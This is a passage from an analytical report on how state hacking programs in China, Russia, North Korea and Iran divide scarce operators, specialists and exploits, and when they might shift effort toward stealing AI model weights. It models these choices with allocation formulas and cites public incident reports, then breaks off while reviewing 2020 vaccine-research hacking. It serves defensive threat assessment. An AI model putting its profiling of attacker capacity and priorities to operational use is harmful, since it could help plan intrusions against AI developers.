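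Live operations use a different kind of infrastructure, which attackers usually abandon once a victim discovers it. It is often cheap. Fancy Bear, a hacking group that Western governments tie to the GRU, spent a little over $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election.

Relay networks of hijacked devices, like the one QTFY ran, let hacking groups share this work. The victim sees a connection from an ordinary household, perhaps in its own city. Devices drop out when their owners replace, update or sometimes restart them, so somebody has to keep finding new ones. If one crew does this for many groups, each group saves the labour. The groups also become harder to tell apart, because their connections all come from the same addresses.

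The number of devices is unlikely to be the limit. The network that American prosecutors linked to Integrity Technology Group had more than 200,000 devices, so even if every operation needed 100 of its own, the network could have served 2,000 operations at once. But customers depend on a common supplier. When the FBI seized the web addresses behind QTFY's relay service, all its users lost the service at once. A careful team may therefore want separate relays for its most important target, so that another group's mistake doesn't expose the operation, but this gives up part of the saving from sharing.

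### Approval, coordination and exposure

More hackers make more work for managers. Somebody has to choose targets, judge the political risk and decide when to stop. In Western forces much of this falls to lawyers and to "targeteers", who nominate targets and assess possible damage. Until 2018, an American operation like Stuxnet required the president's approval.

China, Russia, North Korea and Iran probably have fewer legal checks. Smeets describes Russia as largely unconstrained by law, though he hasn't seen detailed accounts of how it approves operations. But a break-in at one of America's most valuable companies could bring sanctions or retaliation, so senior officials would probably want to decide on it themselves, and their time is much harder to increase than the number of staff at a contractor.

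Managers also have to keep teams out of each other's way, which specialists call deconfliction. Suppose three teams from the same country are inside one company's network, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being discovered in a year. If the company searches its whole network after any discovery and expels everyone, each team's chance of losing access that year rises from 20 percent to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). Kozy's reports of several Chinese groups in the same network suggest that China often fails to keep its teams apart.

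Combining military and espionage units can pool knowledge, but it can also blur the line between their missions and make exposure more likely, as American University notes in its review of Smeets's book. For example, a military unit may want to damage a network that an espionage unit wants to keep monitoring.

When an operation is exposed, the program loses time as well as access. The team has to abandon its servers, replace any tools that the victim found and try again against defenders who now expect it. Specialists who repair the damage cannot work on another target in the meantime.

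### Reading mail and running models

Stolen email is of little use until someone understands it. Suppose a team copies a million messages in a foreign language and a linguist can read 500 a day. At 200 working days a year, reading them all would take ten linguists a year. If software could reliably discard 95 percent, one linguist could read the rest in six months. Even then, the program needs someone who knows the target organisation well enough to recognise which of the remaining 50,000 messages matter. New mail arrives every day, so a successful operation keeps these people busy for as long as it lasts.

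A state that steals model weights doesn't need translators to use them, but it does need engineers who can get the model working, perhaps without the developer's own software, and computers large enough to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A common kind of AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. A laboratory could manage that, but serving millions of users or training an improved version would take far more.

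Using stolen model weights would therefore take AI engineers and chips away from other work, but not linguists. In China, both the engineers and the chips would most likely come from an AI company, which would have to set aside its own work. North Korea and Iran have fewer of both, so the same weights would probably be worth less to them unless they could sell a copy. Delay also matters because a stolen model loses much of its value when its developer releases a better one.

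### Many operators, few specialists

An imaginary program has 6,000 operators and ten specialist teams that find flaws, build tools and test them for well-defended targets. Each difficult operation occupies 15 operators for a year and one specialist team for six months. The program obtains 12 suitable exploits a year, and each works against three difficult targets before somebody discovers it. Its five senior managers can each oversee eight difficult operations.

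| Input | Supply in a year | Difficult operations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6,000 | 400 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 40 |
| Suitable exploits | 12 | 36 |
| Specialist teams | 10 | 20 |

The lowest of the four numbers is 20, so the program can carry out 20 difficult operations a year. These operations occupy 300 operators, or 5 percent of the total, and the rest can work only on easier targets. Doubling the operators to 12,000 would add no difficult operations, while two more specialist teams would add four. With more than 18 teams, the supply of exploits would become the limit.

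Suppose the program wants to run two separate operations against an AI developer. Together they need 30 operators, or 0.5 percent of the total, but they occupy one of the ten specialist teams for the whole year. The opportunity cost is two other difficult operations, perhaps against a foreign ministry and a weapons maker.

Operations also fail. If each operation has five stages, and each stage has an 80 percent chance of success, about a third succeed, so the 20 attempts produce six or seven successes. The program would have to plan on three attempts per success, which would take 15 percent of its specialists' time.

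The limit is less strict in practice. If Joyce is right about persistence, ordinary operators will sometimes get into a difficult target without specialist help. Specialists can also reuse their work. If what a team builds for one target works on a second, the ten teams could support 40 operations, but the 12 exploits would limit the program to 36.

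## What the programs are already tasked to do

China, Russia, North Korea and Iran have standing tasks that would keep their hackers busy even if no AI company existed. These tasks determine what a program gives up when it reassigns a team to target an AI developer. A team can leave some of them for a few months with little loss, but leaving others would mean losing years of work.

### China's standing tasks

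*Here to Stay* (Hmaidi, 2023), a study for the German research institute MERICS, describes how Xi Jinping has widened the official meaning of national security to include the economy and technology. The study draws on EuRepoC, a European database of publicly known attacks. More than 78 percent of the attacks that EuRepoC attributes to Chinese hackers between 2005 and 2021 were meant to steal data, compared with 60 percent of those it attributes to Russian hackers.

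Collecting political intelligence is continuous, because foreign ministries write new messages every day and a team that stops collecting misses them. But some tasks have a deadline. Microsoft (2025) reports that Chinese groups put significant effort into collecting intelligence on the many elections of 2024 or trying to influence them. Other hackers broke into U.S. Steel and SolarWorld, a solar-panel maker, to help Chinese state-owned companies in trade negotiations. Teams on such tasks become available for other work when the vote or the talks end.

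Technology theft is the existing task most similar to an attack on an AI developer. Hmaidi notes that Western security firms and governments agree that the industries China hacks match the priorities in its Five-Year Plans. If Beijing wanted model weights, it could assign a team that now steals chip or aircraft designs, but that team would then have less time to steal those designs.

China's hackers are tasked with targeting Taiwan in both peace and war. Thorne and Haver (2022), in *From Coercion to Invasion*, studied the PLA's textbooks and concluded that it would almost certainly use hacking to disable Taiwanese military and civilian systems during a landing or blockade. Hackers have to learn those networks beforehand, so reconnaissance continues in peacetime. Visible attacks on Taiwan are a poor measure of this reconnaissance. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited in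 August 2022, hostile traffic against government sites reached 23 times the previous daily record, but analysts thought volunteers had probably sent it.

Thorne and Haver found that Chinese spies prioritise large telecoms systems because one break-in can expose many people. The best-known example is Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, according to a White House count in December 2024. It took call records and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said that the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries. American and allied agencies linked the campaign to three Chinese companies that supply the MSS and the PLA.

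Suppose the MSS wants to intercept the calls of 200 officials who use one carrier. A team of 15 inside the carrier's network can replace 200 separate attacks on phones. If the MSS reassigned that team to target an AI developer, it could lose all 200 sources, so the opportunity cost is far higher than that of reassigning a team that reads one ministry's email.

American agencies said in February 2024 that a different group, Volt Typhoon, had entered critical infrastructure networks in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict, because its choice of victims made little sense for ordinary spying. The security company Dragos said the hackers stayed in the network of a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days.

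Holding such access may take few people. If a crew of five needs one working day a month to check on each victim, it can maintain access to about 20. Ten crews could then hold 200 organisations with 50 operators, less than 1 percent of the middle estimate for the number of China's operators. Getting in takes much longer than checking, and a crew that stops checking may find after a year that the victim has replaced the equipment the access relied on. The access produces little intelligence in the meantime, so a spy agency might give it up early, but a military commander who expected a war over Taiwan would want to keep it.

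Finally, the police and the MSS watch dissidents and ethnic minorities abroad. According to the Jamestown Foundation, i-Soon's offer to the police in Bayingolin, the Xinjiang prefecture that wanted data on Uyghurs, listed access to the postal services of Afghanistan and Pakistan, two airlines, and telecoms operators in Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Pakistan. A local police force's interest in its own emigrants can therefore lead to hacking in half a dozen countries.

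The last column of the table is a judgement about how each task would suffer if its team left for six months.

| Chinese task | Main customers | Cost of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Political intelligence | MSS, and the PLA for military subjects | Moderate: six months of messages |
| Technology theft | MSS | Low for most industries, as the plans run for five years |
| Preparation for a war over Taiwan | PLA | Low if no war comes, very high if one does |
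| Telecoms espionage (Salt Typhoon) | MSS and PLA | High: many sources lost at once |
| Access to infrastructure (Volt Typhoon) | Not public, though the purpose suggests the PLA | Moderate: some access lost for good |
| Watching dissidents and minorities | MPS and MSS | Low for the state, high for the local bureau |

### Why people don't move freely between agencies

The PLA, the MSS and the MPS have separate chains of command, and each has its own reasons to keep its hackers. According to Hmaidi, the PLA has concentrated on preparing for combat since 2015, while the MSS has directed the contractors. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the military reforms of that period probably took PLA hackers off civilian targets. Those hackers may have included Unit 61398, which researchers had accused of stealing from American companies for years. The PLA may still have people who could attack an AI developer,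 but somebody above both the PLA and the MSS would have to order them back to commercial work.

Even within the MSS, provincial and city offices seem to specialise by region. The Shanghai office works on the United States and its main Western allies, Zhejiang on northern Europe, and Qingdao on Japan and the Koreas. An American AI company would most naturally be Shanghai's target, though the jet-engine case shows that other offices also attack American firms. The Qingdao office could lend its operators, but its Korean and Japanese linguists would be of little help.

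Police contractors are even further from central technology requirements, which go to the MSS or the PLA. A police bureau pays its contractor to follow people from its own area. A police chief who gave up the contractor would lose intelligence on dissidents and gain nothing, because stealing AI models isn't his job. State security offices accounted for only 22 of the 120 contracts in i-Soon's Chengdu files. If the contracts were of equal size, the MSS could have redirected 18 percent of the Chengdu office's work on its own authority. For the rest, it would have had to outbid the other customers or get Beijing to intervene.

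Outbidding them may not be difficult, because i-Soon already worked for both ministries. Tools can also cross the boundary: RedAlpha, a group best known for attacks on Tibetans in exile, used infrastructure that was also used to hack foreign governments. Winnti, another Chinese group, began by attacking games companies for money, then moved to technology and pharmaceutical firms, and by 2022 was attacking government institutions and embassies. The division between agencies therefore probably delays transfers more than it prevents them. The division may also be deliberate, as the Jamestown Foundation suggests that Beijing could want its agencies to duplicate each other's work and distrust each other so that they cannot conspire against the party's leaders. If so, the leaders may accept some waste to keep themselves safe.

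### North Korea's hackers have to earn money

According to Clifford and colleagues, Kim Jong-un personally sets North Korea's priorities, and hacking units quickly change their work to match his annual speeches to the ruling party. Money has been one of the main priorities since about 2014. Two groups, CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, only steal money. Others, such as Andariel, both steal and spy. Reaper, a secret police group, watches defectors and South Korean activists. Even groups that mainly spy commit some thefts, probably to pay for their own operations.

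Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely used yearly totals for these thefts.

| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea, according to Chainalysis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $660 million | |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Up 103% |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Up 51% |

The latest rise came from a single theft in February 2025, when North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. That was about 15 times the $101 million they took from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Without that theft, the 2025 total would have been about $520 million, well below the previous year's. The totals leave out thefts that Chainalysis has not detected or has blamed on someone else.

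Microsoft reports that remote IT workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars more a year, and their wages are a steadier income than theft. A worker who leaves a job to attack an AI company gives up a salary that is easy to calculate, but one who already works at a technology company may be able to carry out the attack while keeping the job.

When a unit steals money, the opportunity cost of assigning it to other work can be estimated in dollars. If the 1,700 people whom the US Army counted in Bluenoroff, North Korea's money-stealing group, brought in all of the 2025 total, they stole about $1.2 million each, or $18 million for a team of 15. Excluding the Bybit theft, the team's share falls to $4.6 million. If that team instead spent a year attacking an AI developer, with a one in ten chance of success, the stolen weights would have to be worth between $46 million and $180 million to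 Pyongyang to make up for the lost thefts.

These averages are only a starting point, because reassigning the team that robbed Bybit would cost far more than reassigning a team that usually fails. The unit would also object. If it can keep 30 percent of its proceeds, an $18 million loss would cost its members and managers $5.4 million. Kim could overrule the unit or pay it a bonus, but model weights bring in no money until North Korea finds a buyer or a use for them.

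But hackers may sometimes steal more than the country can launder. Clifford and colleagues report that in 2024 thieves who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game, then returned it because they had trouble laundering it. If laundering capacity is what limits revenue, moving a few hackers to other work would cost much less than the average suggests.

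North Korea also saves labour by using criminals' products. Microsoft saw a North Korean group join a ransomware service for the first time. The criminals supplied part of the operation, so the group could concentrate on breaking in. Some of the time saved may go to espionage. Microsoft also observed more phishing emails seeking weapons designs, and it lists defence companies among North Korea's main targets. A missile design has no market price, so Kim has to judge how much stolen money it is worth.

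### Russia and Iran

Russia's three agencies emphasize different tasks. The SVR concentrates on political espionage, while the GRU spies for the military and carries out most of Russia's known sabotage and leaks of stolen documents. The FSB hacks the Kremlin's critics as well as foreign governments. In Microsoft's 2025 figures, 25 percent of Russian activity targeted governments, 13 percent targeted research institutions, and another 13 percent targeted think tanks. Microsoft considers the risk outside Ukraine to be almost entirely espionage.

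Russian groups also seem to be conserving resources. They have cut back on custom-built operations, bought more from criminals, and begun to attack small businesses in countries that support Ukraine, perhaps as an easier way into larger organisations. Microsoft thinks the change in tools is probably a response to exposure by governments and security companies, but a shortage of skilled developers would produce the same pattern. In either case, the remaining developers are probably harder to spare.

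Iran's effort is the most concentrated, with Israel accounting for 64 percent of Iranian activity in the same figures and the United States for 6 percent. Iranian groups also spied on shipping companies in Europe and the Persian Gulf, which could help Iran interfere with trade. At home, the intelligence ministry uses hackers to monitor opponents. According to the US Treasury, Rana's targets included Iranian dissidents and journalists.

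Iran may be able to move people between tasks more easily than China. Microsoft has seen several Iranian groups use increasingly similar methods, which could mean that they share staff, developers or contractors, or that they are trying to confuse investigators. Some of these groups run their operations from free trial and student accounts on Microsoft's cloud, so a shortage of servers is unlikely to limit Iran's operations.

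These mandates change slowly. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), an Italian account of Microsoft's next annual report, describes much the same division, in which China conducts espionage, Russia targets Ukraine and its supporters, Iran targets Israel and the United States, and North Korea seeks both intelligence and money.

### How much already goes to technology firms

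Microsoft publishes the most useful breakdown of state hacking by sector. It counts the warnings it sends customers when it sees a state's hackers targeting them. The latest edition at hand with separate figures for each state is the 2025 report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025.

| Share of warnings | IT | Government | Research and academia | Think tanks and NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 26% | 12% | 14% | 7% |
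| China | 23% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Russia | 10% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| Iran | 21% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| North Korea | 33% | Not in its top ten | 15% | 8% |

The IT sector includes far more than AI developers, and many attacks on it have other aims. Microsoft says Iran breaks into IT providers partly to reach their customers. North Korea's high figure reflects its interest in cryptocurrency and, probably, its use of IT workers. Those workers also explain why half of the warnings about North Korean activity concern the United States. The average for all states is higher than the figures for China, Russia and Iran, so North Korean activity must make up a large part of the total. Much of the apparent interest in technology may therefore come from North Korean IT workers seeking wages.

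Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these because they include intrusions by criminals. Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, put high-technology firms at about 11 percent of its cases in 2024. CrowdStrike, another security company, has for several years found more hands-on intrusions in technology than in any other industry. The headline figures in Microsoft's 2026 report also include criminals. IT accounts for 17 percent and government for 27 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine 3rd in world for recorded cyberattacks* (2026) reports that government's share was 17 percent a year earlier, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from states.

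Statistics that count criminal attacks alongside state ones can hide state activity almost completely. In Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), at least 52 percent of attacks with a known motive were for money and only 4 percent were purely for espionage. A year-long espionage operation inside one ministry counts as one incident, the same as each of the dozens of attacks a criminal can carry out in a week.

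Security companies also see mainly their own customers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Cyberattaques en 2026* (2026) points out that the country shares in the 2026 report cover only activity that Microsoft saw against its clients. This can skew the shares considerably. Ukraine received 11 percent of Microsoft's warnings about Russia in the 2025 report, but the company's separate tracking of Ukraine put the country's share of Russian operations at 25 percent. A sector's share could also be off by more than a factor of two.

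The percentages may also be based on small numbers. Microsoft's map of state activity shows 39 events in Thailand, which received 14 percent of the warnings about China. If both figures come from the same data, there were fewer than 300 Chinese events in the year. A single campaign against 15 software companies would then raise the IT sector's share by several points.

These figures leave out undetected operations, and the most skilled teams probably run a large share of those. Anyone counting Volt Typhoon's victims during its first years would have found none. EuRepoC lists 240 Chinese attacks between 2005 and 2023, or about 13 a year, which is far too few to be the full output of a program with thousands of operators. It also counts very different efforts equally. One entry, the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email servers, affected an estimated 250,000 targets, according to Hmaidi.

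The shares also don't measure the hours spent on each operation. Suppose half of China's 23 percent for IT companies is aimed at reaching their customers, which leaves about 12 percent for the companies' own secrets. The operations in that 12 percent would use 29 percent of China's operator time if each took three times as many hours as the average for its other operations, and 4 percent if each took a third as many. With 6,250 operators, that is between about 270 and 1,800 people.

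Even 270 people would make 18 teams of 15. China could therefore staff several operations against AI developers with operators who already attack technology firms, without reducing its work on Taiwan, telecoms and dissidents. It would probably still have to move specialist teams from other difficult targets.

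## How limited capacity is divided when one target gains value

A program that puts more effort into targeting an AI developer has to decide how many teams to move and which tasks to take them from. Military planners have long treated such choices as a mathematical problem. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, showed how to divide a limited amount of effort between two related tasks for the best overall result. A small illustrative model of the same kind, with invented numbers, helps to show when a shortage of hackers would protect a developer.

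### A program with 100 teams

Suppose a program has 100 team-years of work to hand out each year. It puts x_A teams on AI developers and x_B teams on everything else, and the total value of what they bring in is

a√x_A + b√x_B, where x_A + x_B = 100.

Here a is what a single team would bring in from AI developers in a year, and b is what it would bring in from the best of the other targets. Because of the square roots, each extra team adds less than the one before. Four teams bring in twice as much as one, and nine bring in three times as much.

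The program does best when the last team is worth the same in both uses. If the last team on AI developers brought in more than the last team elsewhere, moving another team across would raise the total, and the program should keep moving teams until the difference disappeared. One more team on AI developers adds about a/(2√x_A), the slope of the curve at that point. At the best division, therefore,

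a/(2√x_A) = b/(2√x_B).

It follows that x_A/x_B = a²/b², so AI developers get a²/(a² + b²) of the teams. The last team now adds the same value on both sides. That value is the shadow price of a team, which is what the program would gain from one more.

Let a² be 1 and b² be 99 at the start. AI developers then get one team, the other targets get 99, and the total value is 100. The table shows what happens as a rises and b stays the same.

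| a, as a multiple of its starting value | Teams on AI developers | Teams on everything else | Effort lost elsewhere | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.0 | None | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 96.1 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 79.8 | 19% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 50% | 0.71 |

When *a* doubles, effort against AI developers nearly quadruples, while effort against the other targets falls by 3 percent. The value the program gets from those other targets falls by only about 1.5 percent, because it cuts its least useful work first. The shadow price hardly changes, which means capacity is barely scarcer than before. A fixed total therefore barely limits how much effort can shift to a target that starts with a small share.

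The number of teams assigned to a target grows by a smaller percentage when that target already takes a large share. If 10 of the 100 teams initially targeted AI developers, doubling a would raise that number to 31 and reduce the effort against other targets by 23 percent. If 50 teams initially targeted them, doubling a would raise the number to 80, an increase of only 60 percent, because the program would be taking teams from increasingly valuable work.

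### How quickly extra teams lose value

The square root is a convenient guess. A more general version raises the number of teams to a power β between 0 and 1, which makes the division x_A/x_B = (a/b)^(1/(1−β)). Extra teams add almost nothing when β is near 0, while the tenth team is nearly as useful as the first when β is near 1. In every row of the next table, AI developers start with one team, and then a doubles.

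| β | Teams on AI developers after a doubles | Effort lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 13.9 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 91.2 | 91% |

The result depends far more on β than on the size of the program, and nobody has measured β for state hacking. A formula in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) offers some help. If each of N independent attempts has a chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. In one of the paper's examples, a target has ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time, so about one attempt in 4,600 gets past all ten. Going from five attempts to ten then doubles the chance of a breach, from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which corresponds to a β of almost 1.

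Each additional team assigned to a target adds less once success becomes likely. If each team has a 20 percent chance of stealing a model's weights, the chance that at least one of two teams succeeds is 36 percent. It is below 40 percent because both may succeed, and a second copy is worth little. A sixth team adds less than 7 percentage points.

Returns also fall when teams resemble each other. Lohn points out that defences that stop one attack usually stop repeats of the same technique. Five teams from the same school, with the same tools and exploit, may therefore be worth little more than one, while a program with varied methods has more reason to send several.

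Search theorists faced the same difficulty. They first worked out where to look for a hidden object by assuming a particular curve of diminishing returns, similar to the one in Lohn's formula. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered this curve fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for others, and extended the theory to other curves.

The square-root rule also gives every target some effort, however small its value, because the first small fraction of a team is always worth sending. Real attackers, however, ignore most targets. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a rational attacker does nothing if spending as much as the prize could justify would still produce fewer than one expected breach. Above that threshold, the attacker never spends more than about 37 percent of what the prize would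 justify.

Suppose each team-year has an independent 2 percent chance of success. If the prize is worth the cost of 50 team-years, the first team-year just covers its cost. If the prize is worth the cost of 60, the program should devote 10 team-years to it, and at 100 it should devote 35, provided the cost of a team-year stays the same. Doubling the prize's value therefore moves a developer from almost no attention to about a third of a 100-team program. A well-defended developer may thus attract little effort for years and then a great deal within a short time, even if its models gain value steadily.

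### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table uses the square root again and changes one assumption in each row. AI developers start with one team, except in the row with a minimum team, where they start with none.

| Assumption | Teams on AI developers when a doubles | Teams when a rises tenfold | Effort lost elsewhere when a doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.9 | 50 | 3% |
| Only two teams have the skill | 2 | 2 | 1% |
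| The program can buy teams at a price of 0.5 | 4 | 100 | None |
| An operation needs at least ten teams | 10 | 50 | 10% |
| A bureau of ten teams can't borrow from others | 3.1 | 9.2 | 2% |
| Transfers take a year | 1 in the first year, then up to 3.9 | 1 in the first year, then up to 50 | Up to 3%, from the first year |

If only two teams are good enough, effort stops rising once a has grown by about 42 percent. This capped case is the closest to the evidence on specialists, who are much scarcer than operators. The cap also gives skilled and ordinary teams different shadow prices. When a has doubled, another skilled team would add 0.71 and another ordinary team 0.50. When a has risen tenfold, a skilled team is worth seven times as much as an ordinary one. The cap therefore strengthens the reasons to train, hire or steal the missing skill, and it lasts only until those efforts succeed.

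The 1 percent figure for effort lost elsewhere is probably too low in this case. The second skilled team was presumably working on another difficult target, and no ordinary team can replace it there.

Suppose instead that the program can buy any number of equally good teams at a constant price p. It then buys until the last team is worth its price, which gives x_A = (a/2p)². At a price of 0.5, the same as the starting shadow price, doubling a raises the effort against AI developers to four teams. The program grows from 100 teams to 103, and the effort against other targets stays the same. For the developer, four teams are practically the same as the 3.9 it faces when the program can only reallocate. Whether a state expands or reallocates therefore makes a large difference to its other targets long before it makes much difference to an AI developer.

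The shadow price also determines when a program should start buying teams. If a team costs 1.0 on the market, the program should keep moving its existing teams to AI developers until the shadow price reaches 1.0. That happens only when a is about 17 times its starting value, and by then three-quarters of the teams are targeting AI developers. The low prices of Chinese contractors suggest that ordinary teams are available well before that point, but skilled ones may not be for sale at any constant price. The total number of teams also need not be fixed from the start. In *Strategic Cyberwarfare*, Lillethun and Sharma (2024) model states that choose how much to invest in cyber capabilities, and find that spending is heaviest when the attacker and the defender place similar effective values on the target.

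#### Minimum teams and saved exploits

Some operations need a minimum size, because a group that lacks an exploit, a tool builder or someone who understands the target may achieve nothing. If that minimum is ten teams, the program assigns no teams to AI developers until *a* has risen by 61 percent, then assigns all ten at once. The number stays at ten until *a* is 3.3 times its starting value, then rises as in the basic model. A developer that expected either flat period to continue would be wrong.

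Lohn also shows why an effort that stops early can be wasted. He considers attackers who learn from each attempt and need an average of 20 tries to break each of 15 defences. They therefore fail 285 times before breaking the last defence, and a team that gives up after 200 failures has stolen nothing. If the defenders detect the team, they may repair everything it broke. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) treats attackers' use of AI similarly, with a fixed cost before the first benefit and smaller returns from each further investment.

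Exploits can also produce jumps, because a program may save one until the stakes are high enough. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, calculate when the program should use it. Their calculation uses stealth, the probability that the exploit will still work next year if the program uses it now, and persistence, the probability that it will still work next year if the program doesn't.

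They illustrate the choice with a die that sets each year's stakes at 1 to 6. If an exploit has a persistence of 80 percent and a stealth of 40 percent, and next year's gains are valued at 90 percent of this year's, the best policy is to use it whenever the stakes are 3 or more. If the die instead shows 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that rare events matter far more, their formula gives a threshold of 8, and the program should hold back half the time instead of a third. An AI developer might therefore first face a state's best exploit when a new model raises the stakes above such a threshold. The probabilities are hard to estimate in practice, and Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* offers an alternative that uses fewer of them.

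#### Separate bureaus and slow transfers

If a single bureau handles AI developers and can't borrow staff, its size becomes the limit. A bureau with ten teams would put 3.1 of them on AI developers after *a* doubled, only slightly fewer than in the basic model. But the added teams would all come from the bureau's other tasks, which would lose 23 percent of their effort while the rest of the program carried on as before. If *a* rose tenfold, the bureau would put 9.2 teams on AI developers and almost abandon its other work. Another team would then be worth 3.3 times as much in that bureau as anywhere else in the program, which would give leaders good reason to order transfers and the bureau good reason to hire contractors.

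Transfers take time because people have to learn a new target and sometimes new skills. In the basic model, moving 2.9 teams after a doubles adds 0.49 to the total value each year. If the teams produce nothing during a year of retraining, the program first loses 1.45 in value and needs another three years to recover it. Moving just one team loses 0.50 and then adds 0.33 a year, so the program recovers the loss in about 18 months. A program that expected its interest in AI developers to be brief would move only one team.

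US figures give some idea of the delay when a state has to train new operators. DefenseScoop reports that an Interactive On-Net Operator, a US military hacker who works inside foreign networks, needs one to three years of training, which costs $220,000 to $500,000. Training a team of 15 would cost $3.3 million to $7.5 million. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Navy and the Air Force require people who take this training to serve for three years. An experienced operator who only changes targets should need much less time, so one to three years is closer to an upper limit on the delay than to a typical delay.

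Spy agencies do reallocate effort, though slowly. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, once devoted around 20 percent of its effort to hostile states. This fell to 16 percent by 2001–02 and 3 percent in 2008–09, then recovered to 14.5 percent in 2013–14, according to RUSI's *The ISC's Russia Report Offers More Critiques of the Intelligence Community*. For growth alone to explain the drop from 16 to 3 percent, without anyone changing jobs, MI5 would have had to become more than five times as large.

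### Where the model is likely to be wrong

No state measures the value of all its hacking in a single unit. Kim Jong-un wants both money and missile designs, and Chinese police bureaus want information that the armed forces would not pay for. Research on the economics of attackers is only a partial guide because much of it concerns criminals. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who spend effort on each victim must look for value that is visible and concentrated in a few hands. AI developers fit that description well. But the criminals in *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* must expect a profit, while a state can pursue a target at a loss for years because a leader considers it important.

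The model also assumes that the program starts from the best possible division of its teams. If three of the 99 other teams were duplicating work, as Kozy reports some Chinese groups do, those three could supply all the teams needed after a doubles, with almost no loss of useful work.

Leaders may also be slow to notice that a target has gained value. Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues studied public budgets in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (2017). In all four countries, most budget items barely changed in a typical year, while a few changed enormously. They favour the explanation that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they neglect the others until the pressure becomes too great, then make up for the delay with a large change.

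The pattern was stronger under less free governments. The study uses L-kurtosis, which is 0.123 for a normal distribution and rises when changes are mostly tiny with a few extreme ones. Russia scored 0.446 when the monitoring group Freedom House rated it partly free and 0.515 when it was rated not free. Baumgartner and colleagues think authoritarian leaders can act quickly but receive less reliable information. They also cite a study of China that attributes the same pattern to restricted information.

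This evidence has limits. The differences between regimes are modest, and Russia's budget was steadier even in its less free years than Turkey's was in its free years. The data cover whole state budgets, but a spy chief can move a team without changing any budget line. Censorship at home should also hide the value of AI less than it hides a social problem, because that value is public knowledge. Still, long neglect followed by a sudden large response seems at least as likely as the smooth adjustment in the model.

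Managers and staff have career and budget reasons to keep existing tasks even after leaders notice that another target has gained value. A manager who gives up a team loses influence, and the team's members lose the expertise that earned them promotion. Suppose leaders overrule the manager only if the team would be worth 50 percent more in its new job. Then no team moves until a, the value of AI developers as a target, has risen by half. When a doubles, 1.8 teams target AI developers, instead of the 3.9 that would without this resistance. When a rises tenfold, 31 teams do, instead of 50. The resistance matters most when the change in value is small.

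AI developers can also respond by improving their security, which the model leaves out. The figure a is the value of success multiplied by its probability. If a developer's model weights double in value while better defences halve a team's chance of stealing them, a stays the same and so does the effort. Other models include both sides. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) has an attacker and a defender who each divide a limited budget among several targets, and *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) does the same for terrorists and governments. But stronger defences may not always discourage an attacker from investing. In *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's AI erodes the defender's protections, so a defender that builds more of them makes the attacker's next investment in AI more worthwhile.

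Once a state has stolen a model's weights, the target is worth less to it, because a second copy of the same weights is worth almost nothing. If *a* falls from 2 to 0.5, the best number of teams falls from 3.9 to about a quarter of one, perhaps enough to maintain access. The number rises again when the developer trains a better model. Any one state's effort might therefore rise and fall, while another state that has no copy would have no reason to slow down.

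## What happened when priorities changed in the past

Governments sometimes change their hackers' priorities, and each change provides a rough test of the three outcomes. When a target becomes more valuable, effort against it should stay flat under a cap. Under reallocation, it should rise while effort elsewhere falls. Under expansion, total effort should rise.

When a target loses value, a program with a fixed number of teams should move them to other work, while one that hires teams as needed should shrink. The program with fixed teams may change nothing at first, because it had wanted to put more effort into the target than it could supply.

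Counts of emails, break-ins and victims are again a poor measure of the hours attackers worked. A war or a pandemic also brings more investigators to the same victims, so the number of known attacks can rise even if the number of attempts does not.

### Vaccine research in 2020

In May 2020 the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, warned that hackers tied to China were trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. In July, Britain, Canada and the United States accused the Russian intelligence group APT29, or Cozy Bear, of targeting vaccine developers. Days later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with stealing from hundreds of companies over more than ten years. The pair had recently looked for weaknesses in the networks of firms working on the virus. In November Microsoft reported that one Russian and two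 North Korean groups had attacked seven companies developing vaccines or treatments.

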